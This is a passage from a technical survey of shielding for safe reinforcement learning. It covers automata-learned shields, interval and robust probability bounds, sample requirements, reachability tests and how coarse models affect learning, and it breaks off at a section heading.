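The learned shield reduced undesired episodes in every problem, by more than 99% for the taxi but only 12% for the self-driving car. Waga and colleagues credit merging for much of the shield's advantage over safe padding, because merging lets it block actions that resemble past mistakes. But the comparison does not isolate that effect, because safe padding also counts a state as unsafe if even one action there is bad. Safe padding often finds no safe action, and the agent then explores as if it had no shield.

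Rewards fell in the two-robot and sidewalk problems. Waga and colleagues think the shield probably blocked useful exploration by generalizing too far from bad experiences. If so, the drops came from merging too many states, but they did not count how many safe actions the shield blocked. Each drop is about twice its standard error, so chance could also explain part of it.

The sidewalk shield also had little information. The agent saw a full camera image, but the shield received only four facts: roughly where the robot was, where it saw a traffic cone, whether it saw the goal, and whether it saw a wall ahead. These have at most 48 combinations, so the shield could tell more than 48 situations apart only by their histories.

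Waga and colleagues prove that the shield is safe if the learned model covers every sequence of moves that the real system allows and gives the same outcomes. RPNI will learn such a model once the data include a sufficient set of examples, but the shield may keep the agent from collecting those examples. They argue that safety still holds in the limit if the agent eventually tries every allowed action and episodes are long enough. The thousands of undesired episodes in the table show how far training can be from that limit.

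### Merging by statistical tests

RPNI assumes that the same moves always have the same outcome. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler, Pranger and colleagues, 2022) drops this assumption by using IOAlergia, which learns an MDP. IOAlergia merges two states unless a statistical test finds a difference in what followed them. With few observations the test may miss a real difference, so IOAlergia can also merge states too early.

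Tappler and colleagues tested shielding with learned models on 24 grid worlds with slippery tiles and pits. After every 1,000 episodes, they learned a new model and built a new shield from it. The shield allowed an action if the chance of avoiding a pit over the next two steps was at least 95% of the best chance available.

The shield's benefit varied with the layout and size of the world. In the largest of the worlds with walls, shielded agents consistently reached the goal after about 18,000 episodes, while unshielded agents still failed to do so reliably after 30,000. The shield made hardly any difference in the smallest worlds with walls. It also made hardly any difference in worlds with slippery shortcuts, where agents found safe paths without help.

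Leaving out a distinction can make a learned model larger. To keep the model small, Tappler and colleagues recorded only the terrain and any neighboring pits, not the agent's position. Yet in the three smallest worlds with walls, the learned model had slightly more states than the world had tiles. Without positions, different tiles can look identical, and the same action can then seem to have unpredictable results. The algorithm therefore creates separate states for different histories, much as Pan and colleagues' robot uses memory.

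Tappler and colleagues treat untried actions differently during and after training. During training, the model assumes that an untried action leaves the agent where it is, so the shield usually allows it. For the final shield, they propose assuming that an untried action leads to a violation, so the shield blocks it if a safer action is available.

### Later approaches

Heck and colleagues list automata learning among the ways to shield an agent without a known model, but they describe the resulting safety models as approximate. Several newer methods avoid the choice of which histories to merge. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments via Adaptive Shielding* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2024) trains a neural network to separate safe from unsafe state-action pairs. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that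 the states and possible transitions are known and learns only the transition probabilities.

*Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* builds a finite abstraction of an unknown continuous system from data and proves that the shield's guarantees also hold for the system itself.

For methods that merge histories, von Berg and Aichernig have extended AALpy, the library that Tappler and colleagues used, so that researchers can easily change when two states count as compatible and how a merge is scored. One ready-made option prefers merges that have passed more compatibility checks, an idea related to MinDepth. Researchers could use the extension to vary how readily states merge and count the safe actions that each shield blocks. Neither Waga and colleagues nor Tappler and colleagues did this.

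## Interval bounds on successors and probabilities

A model can keep every relevant state separate and still be too coarse, often because it gives only bounds on where an action leads or how likely each outcome is. A sound shield must account for every possibility within those bounds, so wide bounds make it block safe actions, just as large cells do.

### Boxes around the next state

To find where an action can lead from anywhere in a cell, a program has to compute with sets of states. The simplest are boxes, which consist of one interval for each variable. The true set of successors is rarely a box, so the program encloses it in one. The box then includes some states the system cannot reach.

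Suppose a system rotates its state by 45 degrees around the origin at every step, and starts in an upright square with sides of length 1 centered on the origin. After one step the square stands on a corner, and the smallest upright box around it has sides of length √2. If the program continues from this box instead of the rotated square, the next step multiplies the sides by √2 again. After eight steps the real square is back where it started, but the box is (√2)⁸ = 16 times as wide.

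Numerical analysts call this the wrapping effect. With walls 2.5 units from the origin on each side, the real square never comes near them, because its corners are only 0.71 units from the origin. But the fifth box extends 2.8 units from the origin, so a program that relies on these boxes can prove safety for only four steps.

Boxing more often makes the result worse. If the program splits the full turn into 16 steps of 22.5 degrees, the last box is 72 times as wide as the square. As the steps get smaller, the factor approaches e^(2π), about 535. A program that followed the square through the whole turn and boxed it once at the end would get the exact answer.

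A shield on a grid needs successors for only one control period at a time, so its boxes do not grow from one period to the next in this way. But the empty corners of even a single box can touch extra cells, and each extra cell adds a spurious transition.

### Set-based analysis of the bouncing ball

In their 2023 paper, Brorholt and colleagues compared their sampling method with the reachability tool JuliaReach. For the comparison, they let an opponent freely choose the ball's behavior instead of leaving it random. JuliaReach divided each control period of 0.1 time units into 50 or 100 shorter steps.

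| Method | Granularity | Setting | Computing time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 0.02 | 4 points per dimension | 2m 14s | No violation found |
| JuliaReach | 0.02 | | | No shield found |
| Sampling | 0.01 | 4 points per dimension | 19m | No violation found |
| JuliaReach | 0.01 | Time step 0.002 | 24h 30m | Start rejected |
| JuliaReach | 0.01 | Time step 0.001 | 41h 5m | Safe by construction |

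The two JuliaReach runs at 0.01 used the same grid, but only the first rejected the initial state, because its bounds were too wide. The second run used a shorter time step, which tightened the bounds enough for the state to be accepted. A designer who had stopped after the first run might have blamed the grid and made it finer, which would have required much more computation.

More steps widened the bounds in the rotation example but tightened them here, so the main error probably came from approximating the ball's motion within each time step rather than from repeated boxing.

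The ball's motion between bounces is linear, which makes this kind of analysis relatively fast. Most of the computing time was due to the number of cells. With 3.6 million cells and two actions, JuliaReach had to run 7.2 million queries, at about 20 milliseconds each.

Because sampling can only miss transitions and JuliaReach can only add them, the exact shield for this grid allows everything JuliaReach's shield allows and nothing the sampled shield forbids. Brorholt and colleagues overlaid the sampled and JuliaReach shields and found that they largely agreed, with JuliaReach's slightly stricter. At the shorter time step, rigorous bounds therefore reduced permissiveness only a little but took 130 times as long to compute.

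### Bounds on probabilities

If the designer accepts some risk, the model must also include probabilities, and these are often uncertain. An interval MDP gives each transition a lower and an upper bound instead of an exact probability. A robust MDP generalizes this to any set of possible probabilities. In both, the agent picks an action, and an adversary then picks the probabilities from those the model allows.

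Let V(s) be the agent's risk of ever reaching an unsafe state from s, if the agent plays as safely as possible and the adversary does its worst. V(s) is 1 if s is unsafe. For other states,

V(s) = min over a of max over μ in P(s, a) of Σ μ(s′) V(s′),

where P(s, a) is the set of probability distributions the adversary may choose after action a, and the sum runs over the next states s′. This is a worst-case version of the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of its successors. A program starts with V = 0 in every state that is not unsafe and applies the equation repeatedly until the values settle.

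Intervals make the adversary's best choice easy to compute. Suppose an action on a mountain trail can lead to a fall, a narrow ledge or a wide path.

| Next state | Risk from there | Bounds on probability | Adversary's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall | 1 | 0.05 to 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Ledge | 0.5 | 0.10 to 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Path | 0 | 0.50 to 0.80 | 0.50 |

The adversary first gives each outcome its lower bound, which uses up 0.65. It then assigns the remaining 0.35, starting with the most dangerous outcome. The fall gets 0.15, which brings it to its upper bound, and the ledge gets the other 0.20. The worst-case risk is 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.35. If the true probabilities are 0.10, 0.25 and 0.65, the true risk is 0.225. A shield with a limit of 30% would block this action even though its true risk is below the limit.

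Replacing an interval with a narrower one inside it never raises the worst-case risk, because this only removes choices from the adversary. The same is true of splitting a cell.

*Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs* (Huynh, Parker and Feng, 2025) gives a small example of how interval width affects what an agent may do. A robot must reach its goal with a probability of at least 0.65. A fast action reaches it directly with a probability of about 0.78, and a safer, medium action has to be used twice. If every probability can be off by up to 0.1, the robot may use only the fast action, whose worst case is 0.68. If the error is at most 0.05, it may use either. The medium action is more sensitive to the error because the error affects both of its steps.

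### An action that has never failed

Probability bounds usually come from counting outcomes. Suppose an agent has tried an action N times without a failure. The obvious estimate of the failure probability is zero, but a small N is weak evidence. The Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for an unknown proportion, gives the upper bound

u = 1 − (τ/2)^(1/N),

where τ is the accepted chance that the interval is wrong. If the true failure probability were u, the chance of N successes in a row would be (1 − u)^N. The formula picks the u for which this chance is τ/2, and the other half of τ is reserved for errors in the lower bound.

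At 95% confidence, τ is 0.05. The upper bound is then 0.31 after 10 trials and 0.036 after 100.

If the agent has to use the action ten times in a row, the worst-case risk after 100 trials is 1 − (1 − 0.036)^10, or 0.31, the same as for one use after 10 trials. The two are exactly equal because raising (τ/2)^(1/100) to the tenth power gives (τ/2)^(1/10). A task that requires an action k times therefore takes k times as many trials to reach the same bound as a single use.

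The table shows which limits on risk block the action, and how many trials without a failure it takes to unblock it.

| Permitted risk | One use, 10 trials | One use, 100 trials | Ten uses, 100 trials | Trials needed for one use | Trials needed for ten uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | 6 | 54 |
| 20% | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked | 17 | 166 |
| 5% | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked | 72 | 720 |
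| 1% | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | 368 | 3,671 |

These figures are for a single interval. All of a shield's intervals must be right together, so the program divides the accepted chance of error among them. One gridworld in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* has 225 states and five actions. If the designer doesn't know which transitions are possible, there are 225 × 225 × 5, or about 253,000, intervals. At an overall confidence of 95%, the bound after 100 trials without a failure rises from 0.036 to 0.15.

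The choice of formula matters about as much. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a margin of √(ln(2/τ) / 2N) on either side of the estimate after N trials. Around an estimate of zero, the margin after 100 trials is 0.136, nearly four times the Clopper-Pearson bound. Hoeffding's inequality needs 738 trials to bring the bound below 5%, while Clopper-Pearson needs 72. Galesloot and colleagues chose the inequality for its simplicity and note that tighter intervals may be possible.

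No number of successful trials brings the upper bound on the probability of failure down to zero. If every action in every state might fail with some small probability, an agent that acts forever has a worst-case risk of 100%, so it cannot meet any lower limit on risk. Designers therefore often assume that they know which transitions are possible, or they assume a minimum probability for every transition that exists. If that minimum is 5% and an action has led to the same state in all 72 trials, they can conclude with 95% confidence that it leads nowhere else.

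### From worst-case risk to allowed actions

Shields can use the same worst-case risk in different ways. Suppose the limit is 5% and an agent acts twice, each time choosing between an action with a 4% risk and one with no risk. Taking the risky action both times would bring the total risk to 7.8%.

The shield of Galesloot and colleagues allows an action if the risk from the current state onward stays within the limit, assuming the agent makes the safest possible choices afterward. It does not count risk the agent has already taken, so it allows the risky action both times, and the total risk can exceed 5%.

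*Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* instead assumes that the agent may later take the most dangerous actions still allowed. Its algorithm removes the risky action from the first step and keeps it at the second. The total risk stays within the limit, but an agent that would rather take the risk at the first step can't.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the agent a risk budget. With each action, the agent assigns a budget to every possible next state. Each new budget must be at least an upper bound on the unavoidable risk from that state, and the average of the new budgets, under the adversary's worst probabilities, may not exceed the current budget. In the example, an agent that takes the first risky action and survives has a budget of 1.04% left, since 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.0104 = 0.05. It may then take the second risk with a probability of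 only 26%. An agent that skips the first risk may take the second with probability 1.

The agent thus declares in advance how it will divide its risk, which avoids the limit that Heck and colleagues proved for shields that observe only the agent's choices.

Wide intervals reduce the risk the agent can assign within this budget. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with probability one half each, and the budget is 10%. The agent can then assign a risk of 20% to one state and none to the other, provided the other carries no unavoidable risk. If the probabilities are known only to lie between 0.4 and 0.6, it can assign at most 16.7%, because the adversary will give that state a probability of 0.6.

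### What the robust shield guarantees

Besides soundness, the paper proves that for every safe policy, the shield permits a policy whose expected return is at most slightly lower. If the program computes the unavoidable risk exactly, and the risk at the start is below the limit, no expected return is lost.

The result about reward requires the sequence of abstract states and actions to determine the real sequence. This holds trivially if the abstraction merges no states. It also holds in the paper's version of the game Pacman, where the shield ignores the coins. There are up to 2²⁸ arrangements of coins, but Pacman's path determines which coins are left.

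The condition fails in one of the paper's media-streaming tests. The agent fills a buffer quickly or slowly, and fast filling tends to raise a danger level. The shield tracks the danger level and the time but not how full the buffer is, which changes at random. A policy might take more risk when the buffer is empty and less when it is full, and stay within the limit on average. The shield cannot give these two cases different budgets, because both belong to the same abstract state. It may therefore block such a policy, although the policies it permits are still safe.

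For probabilities learned from samples, another theorem limits how much reward the shield can cost. If the total return always lies between −B and B, the model is finite and the learned model has the right set of transitions, the loss is at most 2Bε, with

ε = ε_β + ηH / (κ + ηH).

Here ε_β is the error from approximating the unavoidable risk, and η is the largest error in the learned probabilities. H bounds the expected number of steps until a run has either failed or become permanently safe, and κ is the margin by which some policy is guaranteed to satisfy the safety limit.

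Suppose ε_β is zero, κ is 0.05 and H is 50. An error η of 0.001 gives ε = 0.5, so the guarantee allows a loss of up to half the range of possible returns. Reducing η to 0.0001 lowers ε to 0.09. Small errors matter more when runs are long or when even the safest policy is close to the limit. The paper's general value for H grows exponentially with the number of states, so the theorem is more useful as evidence that the loss eventually disappears than as a guide to how many samples to collect.

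### How many samples a shield needs

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* tested this shield on two versions each of media streaming, Pacman and a gridworld with bombs. A simulator supplied between 10 and 20,000 samples for every state-action pair, and the intervals had an overall confidence of 95%. The comparison included one shield that used the true probabilities and another that treated the observed frequencies as exact.

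With few samples, the robust method sometimes produced no shield. In the version of Pacman with slippery moves, the intervals were so wide that the method could not show that even the safest policy met the limit, which allowed a 50% risk. This is the probabilistic counterpart of a grid that rejects the initial state. If the possible transitions were unknown, the method also needed a minimum number of samples to identify them.

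Once there were enough samples to construct a shield, the agents met the safety requirement. At first they were safer than required and earned lower rewards, but as the samples increased, their rewards approached those under the shield with the true probabilities. Agents under the shield that used the observed frequencies as probabilities often earned high rewards early on, but they frequently broke the safety limit at small and moderate sample sizes.

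Each evaluation used only 15 episodes. By the Clopper-Pearson formula, 15 episodes without a violation rule out only risks above 22%, so for the problems with limits of 1% and 5%, the proof is stronger evidence of safety than the tests.

The method also needs a lot of data. The gridworld has 1,125 state-action pairs, so sampling each one 20,000 times would take 22.5 million simulated steps. Pacman has 4,624 states if the coins are ignored, so the same sampling would take 92 million steps for each action. This is feasible with a simulator that can start from any state, but few physical systems can do that.

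Galesloot and colleagues worked with datasets that the agent could not add to. When no action meets the limit, their shield permits the safest action and any others that are almost as safe. In one test, Frozen Lake, an agent crosses an 8-by-8 grid of ice with holes in it. With small datasets, the shielded agents avoided the holes but never reached the goal.

Unshielded agents trained on the same amount of data also missed the goal, so the shield was not the only reason for this failure. The unshielded agents also took unsafe actions. With larger datasets, shielded agents did as well as unshielded ones.

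### Bounds that combine grid, noise and learning error

For a continuous system, the grid creates probability intervals even if nothing is random. When the robot on the 4-meter platform, with cells 1.5 meters long, steps right from the first cell, it reaches the second cell if it starts at half a meter or beyond, and otherwise stays in the first. The probability of reaching the second cell is 0 from some positions and 1 from others, so the only sound interval is [0, 1].

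Learning the dynamics from data widens the intervals further. To account for this, Jackson, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression*, predict the next state with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. From this they derive a margin e that the prediction error exceeds only with a small, known probability.

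The lower bound on the probability of landing in a cell comes from shrinking the cell by e on every side and checking whether all predictions fall inside. The upper bound comes from enlarging the cell by e and checking whether any prediction falls inside. If some predictions fall near an edge, the interval runs from 0 to 1 or close to it.

Smaller cells help only while they are large compared with the learning error. Jackson and colleagues used cells 0.25 wide and a margin of 0.12 on each side, which left shrunken cells only 0.01 wide. If they had halved the cell width and kept the margin, the shrunken cells would have been empty, and every lower bound on the probability of moving between cells would have been zero.

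Choosing a smaller margin does not solve the problem either, because the data may not support it, so a finer grid also needs better predictions. When Jackson and colleagues repeatedly reduced the margin for one of their systems while keeping the same cells, the region they could prove safe for two steps shrank to almost nothing.

*Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* (2024) used this approach to build shields and added random disturbances. It divided the possible disturbances into parts, computed the bounds for each part, and weighted them by probability. One test used a system with two variables that had to stay inside a square forever. After training on 1,000 data points for each action, the shield kept all of a million simulated runs safe for 1,000 steps.

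The larger test used a satellite with 35 modes of operation, such as pointing at the sun or photographing a target. The model had six variables, including battery power and wheel speed, and was learned from 125,000 data points per mode. The paper calls its 51,450 states a fine discretization, but that is only about six intervals per variable. The permitted risk was 5%.

When the satellite had to stay safe for the next two steps, the method found actions that met the limit in 59.6% of the states and none in another 20.4%. Most of the rest were presumably unsafe to begin with. When the satellite had to stay safe forever, no action met the limit in any state.

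That result probably has more to do with the model than with the satellite. In simulation, all 1,000 satellites under the two-step shield survived ten orbits with their modes chosen at random, and all 1,000 without a shield failed. The paper's explanation is that the model recorded how fast the wheels turned but not in which direction, so it merged states that behave differently. Wide bounds accumulating over an unlimited number of steps may also have contributed.

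### Updating the bounds during training

A simulator or a dataset can supply samples before a shield exists. If an agent learns from its own experience instead, the shield may block the actions whose risk most needs measuring. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this case with a program that computes new intervals and a new shield after every 1,000 episodes.

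Suppose the risk of an action lies between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses the upper bound and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the lower bound and allows it. The robust shield treats an action that has hardly been tried much like one that has often failed. If the agent can never try the blocked action, the interval stays wide and the action stays blocked.

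The paper's solution is to let the agent ignore the shield on the 5% of steps when it explores, picking at random from all actions, including blocked ones. When the researchers restricted these steps to allowed actions, agents in two of the five test problems missed better routes. Exploring this way makes training less safe but tightens the bounds later.

The default version uses robust intervals that adapt quickly to new data but carry no statistical guarantee. In the "gravity" problem, the agent earns rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well that may pull it in. With the default settings, the final policies earned an average of 8.27 and were unsafe in 3.9% of episodes. With a shield computed from the true probabilities, the final policies earned 19.86 and were unsafe in 4.5%. Not knowing the probabilities thus reduced the reward by more than half, at a similar level of risk. Some of that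 loss may have occurred because the agent had to relearn whenever the shield changed.

The timing of updates also had a large effect. The table gives the average reward of the final policies and the share of episodes that were unsafe for three of the problems. In "antlion," an ant has to get past a predator, and in "sinkholes," an agent looks for goals among holes.

| Episodes between updates | Antlion | Sinkholes | Gravity |
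|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | −10.74, 9.7% unsafe | 78.71, 5.4% unsafe | −2.32, 0.0% unsafe |
| 1,000 | 5.27, 4.5% unsafe | 57.05, 3.6% unsafe | 8.27, 3.9% unsafe |
| 2,000 | 6.06, 4.0% unsafe | 57.93, 3.6% unsafe | 12.92, 8.2% unsafe |

Frequent updates did worst in antlion and gravity but earned the most in sinkholes. One possible reason is that an early update rests on little data, so the new shield favors the few routes the agent has tried. Whether that helps would then depend on how good those routes are.

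Looking further ahead made the shield stricter, as the example of repeating an action ten times suggests. In the gravity problem, agents earned a reward of 24.61 with a shield that looked 6 steps ahead, but 47.1% of episodes were unsafe. At 100 steps, the reward fell to 8.27 and the unsafe share to 4.0%. At 200 steps, they were 1.24 and 1.5%. The true risk and the error in the bounds both accumulate over more steps, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

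Wide intervals can also make an agent less safe. In an aircraft problem, the agent must keep its distance from another plane that changes altitude at random. The final policies were unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, above the 5% limit. For most of training, no action met the limit, so the shield fell back on whichever actions looked safest, usually the ones the agent had tried most often, because their intervals were the narrowest. The shield then kept the agent on a mediocre route, even where a safer but less familiar one may have existed.

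## Studies of learning: when a shield leaves the task out of reach

A shield can block many safe actions without harming the agent's task, or block a single one and make the task impossible. An agent that learns under a shield can face four outcomes:

- The best safe policy remains available, so the shield costs nothing.
- The agent can complete the task, but only with policies that earn less than the best safe one.
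- The agent can stay safe forever, but no allowed sequence of actions reaches the goal.
- The shield allows no action in the initial state, as with the car-following problem at a granularity of 1.

A shielded agent's reward should be compared with that of the best safe policy, not the best policy overall. In the "crossroads" problem from *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an agent picks one of two roads and follows it for 100 steps. Under shields with a lookahead of up to 75 steps, agents took the more rewarding road and earned 9.57, but 40.1% of their episodes were unsafe. Under shields with a lookahead of at least 100 steps, they took the safe road and earned 5.12. The permitted risk was 5%, so the lower reward resulted from the safety requirement and does not mean that the shield was too strict.

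Two results show that a shield can leave reward almost unreduced when the model is exact, but neither covers a coarse model. Heck and colleagues showed this for absolute safety. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a similar result for a limited risk: the best policy under its shield yields a safe policy for the original MDP that earns almost as much reward as the best safe one.

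### Safe, but unable to move

On the river, the shield for 2-kilometer cells allows only rowing, which holds the boat in place. A boat at half a kilometer could safely drift once to a dock at 1.5 kilometers, but this shield keeps it where it is forever, even though the shield is sound, is not empty, and always allows the boat an action. The robot on the 4-meter platform had the same problem and could never step into its goal.

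A shield can leave the task out of reach because safety alone does not require progress. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that a robot can usually stay safe by never moving. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes a conservative shield that often forces each of several agents on a grid to stay put.

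In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Baheri and Wei (2026) build shields for software agents that act by calling tools, such as commands to delete a file. One action, halting, hands control to a human and ends the task safely. A shield that allows only halting therefore meets any limit on risk. Baheri and Wei call this shield "safe and useless," but their algorithm can always fall back on it.

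To avoid that result, the algorithm removes actions one at a time until the shield meets the limit. Baheri and Wei argue that it should not simply minimize the number of removals, because the way to make the start safe with the fewest removals is to keep the agent from leaving it. Instead, they weight each action by how often a goal-pursuing policy would use it. The algorithm then first removes the actions the task doesn't need, and tends to block access to the hazard instead of confining the agent.

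### A reachability test

Before training, a designer can check whether the goal is still reachable under the shield. The designer deletes from the model every action the shield blocks, then searches what remains for a path from the start to the goal. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) calls the reduced model a shielded MDP, or a shielded transition system if the model has no probabilities.

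Let T be the set of goal states and σ(C) the actions the shield allows in cell C. Let P be the smallest set that contains every cell overlapping T and every cell C with

∃a ∈ σ(C) ∃D ∈ P (C –a→ D).

A program computes P by starting with the goal cells. In each round, it adds the cells from which some allowed action may lead to a cell already in the set. It stops when a round adds no new cells.

If the start lies outside P, the agent cannot reach the goal on the real system under the shield, whatever learning algorithm it uses and however long it trains. An over-approximation includes every real step, so if a real run under the shield reached the goal, the cells along that run would form a path in the model, and the start would be in P.

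A start inside P does not prove that the robot can reach the goal, because the model's path may rely on spurious transitions. On the platform with 0.8-meter cells, robots at 0.3 and 0.5 meters share a cell. The model has a path from that cell to the goal, but only the robot at 0.3 meters can reach the goal.

To prove that the goal can be reached, the program has to let the opponent choose among the successors. Let Q be the smallest set that contains every cell wholly inside T and every cell C with

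∃a ∈ σ(C) ∀D (C –a→ D ⇒ D ∈ Q).

From a cell in Q, the agent can always pick an action whose successors all joined Q in earlier rounds, so it is certain to reach the goal. Starts in P but not in Q remain undecided.

A coarse model can also make the test miss the failure it is meant to find. On the 2-kilometer grid, the boat at half a kilometer and the dock at 1.5 kilometers lie in the same cell, so that cell is in P from the beginning. The remedy is to keep the coarse shield but run the test on a finer grid. If the designer cuts the cell in half, the boat may still only row in each half. Rowing from [0, 1) leads only back to [0, 1), which does not contain the dock, so the test now proves that the boat can never reach the dock. A designer who can build the finer model everywhere might as well compute the shield from it, but the test needs only the cells that the agent can reach from its start.

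If the transitions come from simulations, some may be missing, so finding no path to the goal does not prove that the goal is unreachable under the shield. If the simulator is accurate, a single simulated run that reaches the goal under the shield proves that the goal is reachable from that run's starting point.

When a task has a time limit, we also have to check that the shielded agent can reach the goal in time. In the "Refuel" problem from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, a rover with limited energy and uncertain movements has to cross a grid. Whenever it might stray too far from a charging station, the shield makes it turn back and recharge. With very short episodes, the shielded rover never reached the goal, while an unshielded one often got there in under 13 steps by risking an empty battery. With longer episodes the disadvantage faded, since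 the shielded rover had time for several attempts. The test gives a lower bound on the time needed, because if the start joins P only in round k, no run under the shield reaches the goal in fewer than k steps.

An agent may also fail to find a route that exists. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* maps where agents went during 10,000 episodes of the antlion problem. The agent found narrow paths to the goal under two shields based on probability intervals, but it almost never left the area around its start under one based on point estimates. Either the point-estimate shield blocked every good route or the agent failed to find one. Testing whether the goal can be reached under that shield would help to tell which.

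### Shields that keep the goal reachable

A shield can itself keep the goal reachable by blocking actions that lead to dead ends, as the shields in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, by Carr, Jansen and colleagues, do. They prove that an agent under such a shield reaches the goal with probability 1 if it keeps trying every allowed action in the states it keeps visiting. The theorem sets no upper limit on how long this takes.

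It also requires a model with exactly the right set of possible transitions, whereas an over-approximation is enough for a shield that only avoids bad states. In a coarse model, a spurious transition may be the only route to the goal, and the shield would then let the agent into a real dead end. Letting the opponent choose the successors, as in the definition of Q, avoids this mistake but makes the shield stricter.

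### Returns under two shields for the same task

In their 2024 paper, Brorholt and colleagues trained agents on three tasks under two shields. One shield used a grid in the system's original coordinates, and the other used a grid in transformed coordinates that suit the system better. The agents also learned in either set of coordinates. Comparing the two shields comes close to measuring how much a badly fitting grid hinders learning.

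The satellite receives a reward each time it reaches a destination, which then reappears somewhere else. The player should hit the ball as rarely as possible. The cart receives a penalty each time it strays more than 2.4 meters from where it started.

| Task | Agent learns in | No shield | Original-grid shield | Transformed-grid shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite (higher is better) | Original coordinates | 1.123 | 0.786 | 1.499 |
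| Satellite (higher is better) | Transformed coordinates | 0.917 | 0.889 | 1.176 |
| Bouncing ball (lower is better) | Original coordinates | 39.897 | 37.607 | 36.593 |
| Bouncing ball (lower is better) | Transformed coordinates | 39.128 | 40.024 | 39.099 |
| Cart-pole (lower is better) | Original coordinates | 0.007 | 0.019 | 0.001 |
| Cart-pole (lower is better) | Transformed coordinates | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

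The paper describes these figures as cumulative over 1,000 episodes, but they are probably averages per episode, since keeping a ball in play for two minutes takes dozens of hits. The transformed-grid shield had the best or tied-best result in every row.

The effect was largest for the satellite. Among agents that learned in the original coordinates, the one under the original-grid shield earned about half as much as the one under the transformed-grid shield, and 30% less than the one without a shield. This may be because the original grid blocks a large area around the central obstacle. Destinations appear at random, and a new one appears only after the satellite reaches the old one, so a destination inside the blocked area could keep the agent from earning anything more. Brorholt and colleagues did not test this explanation.

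For the ball, the two shields differ by only 3% when the agent learns in the original coordinates. The cart-pole penalties are so small that the differences may mean little, especially because the paper gives no measure of spread for any of its numbers.

The comparison between the two shields does not isolate the effect of coarseness. Brorholt and colleagues matched the grids by eye, and they note that neither shield is more permissive than the other. For the ball, one grid has 520,000 cells and the other has 650. The results therefore reflect which actions each shield blocks as well as how many.

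The unshielded agents are a poor baseline for a different reason. They can act unsafely, so a satellite can earn rewards by flying through obstacles. Despite this freedom, the unshielded satellite earned less than the one under the transformed-grid shield. It could have followed the same policy, so it must have learned less well. Poor learning may also explain part of the low score under the original-grid shield. Computing the best possible return under each shield would separate the effect of the shield's restrictions from the effect of poor learning.

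### Adding the shield only after training

Experiments by Brorholt and colleagues in 2023 show how much performance can vary under the same shield. In the car-following problem, where training under the shield performed better than adding it afterwards, they also tried four ways of choosing a safe replacement when the shield overrides an action. The unshielded training lasted 12,000 episodes, and the optimized ways of choosing a replacement were trained for another 4,000.

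| When the shield is active and how it picks replacements | Average cost | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| After training, at random | 11,371 | 13.50 |
| After training, to minimize interventions | 11,791 | 11.43 |
| After training, to minimize cost | 10,768 | 17.43 |
| After training, by the agent's own preference | 11,493 | 14.55 |
| During training | 6,912 | not applicable |

Even with the lowest-cost replacement actions, adding the shield after training led to a 56% higher cost than training under it. The shield allowed both kinds of agent the same actions, so the better policies were available to both. A poor result from a post-shield is therefore weak evidence that the shield is too strict. Minimizing interventions gave the highest cost, which is another reason not to use the intervention rate as a measure of lost performance.

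Brorholt and colleagues saw the same tendency in their other problems. Unshielded agents trained with small penalties for safety violations had the lowest costs overall but were unsafe.

A post-shield can also leave an agent stuck even when the goal is reachable. If the trained policy always heads for a route that the shield blocks, the shield may keep turning it back at the same point although another route is open. *Follow the STARs* (2025) addresses this with a post-shield that enforces progress as well as safety. The shield uses the history of the run to check whether the agent is making the required progress, and designers can adjust, while the agent is running, how strongly the shield intervenes.

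### When restriction speeds up learning

Blocking actions can also help an agent learn. In the 2023 version of their study, Carr and colleagues trained agents on six grid problems where rewards are rare and the agent can't observe the full state. In a maze with hidden traps, an agent that acted at random crashed after about 12 steps on average. With the shield, the same agent could not crash, and it reached the goal after about 47 steps. A learner that starts by acting almost at random therefore finds the reward much sooner with the shield.

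Agents without a shield sometimes failed at the task too. In "Avoid," an agent has to cross a grid without getting caught by patrolling robots. Unshielded agents learned to hide in a corner, which gave them a return of about −100, while the best possible return was 991.

In "Evade," however, where the agent must reach an exit before a faster robot catches it, trained agents improved only marginally with the shield. The shield rarely restricted trained agents, and the collisions it prevented were unlikely anyway. It raised a random agent's chance of reaching the exit from about 1% to 8%.

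*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* also found that agents learned faster with a shield. On a slippery cliff beside lava, agents earned high rewards early in training under shields with risk thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, so the goal stayed reachable even when the threshold was ten times stricter.

This evidence comes from shields built from models with correct transitions. They sped up learning by removing dangerous moves and, in the experiments of Carr and colleagues, dead ends. A coarse shield also removes useful moves, and these experiments do not show how many it can remove before the benefit disappears.

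### Switching the shield off

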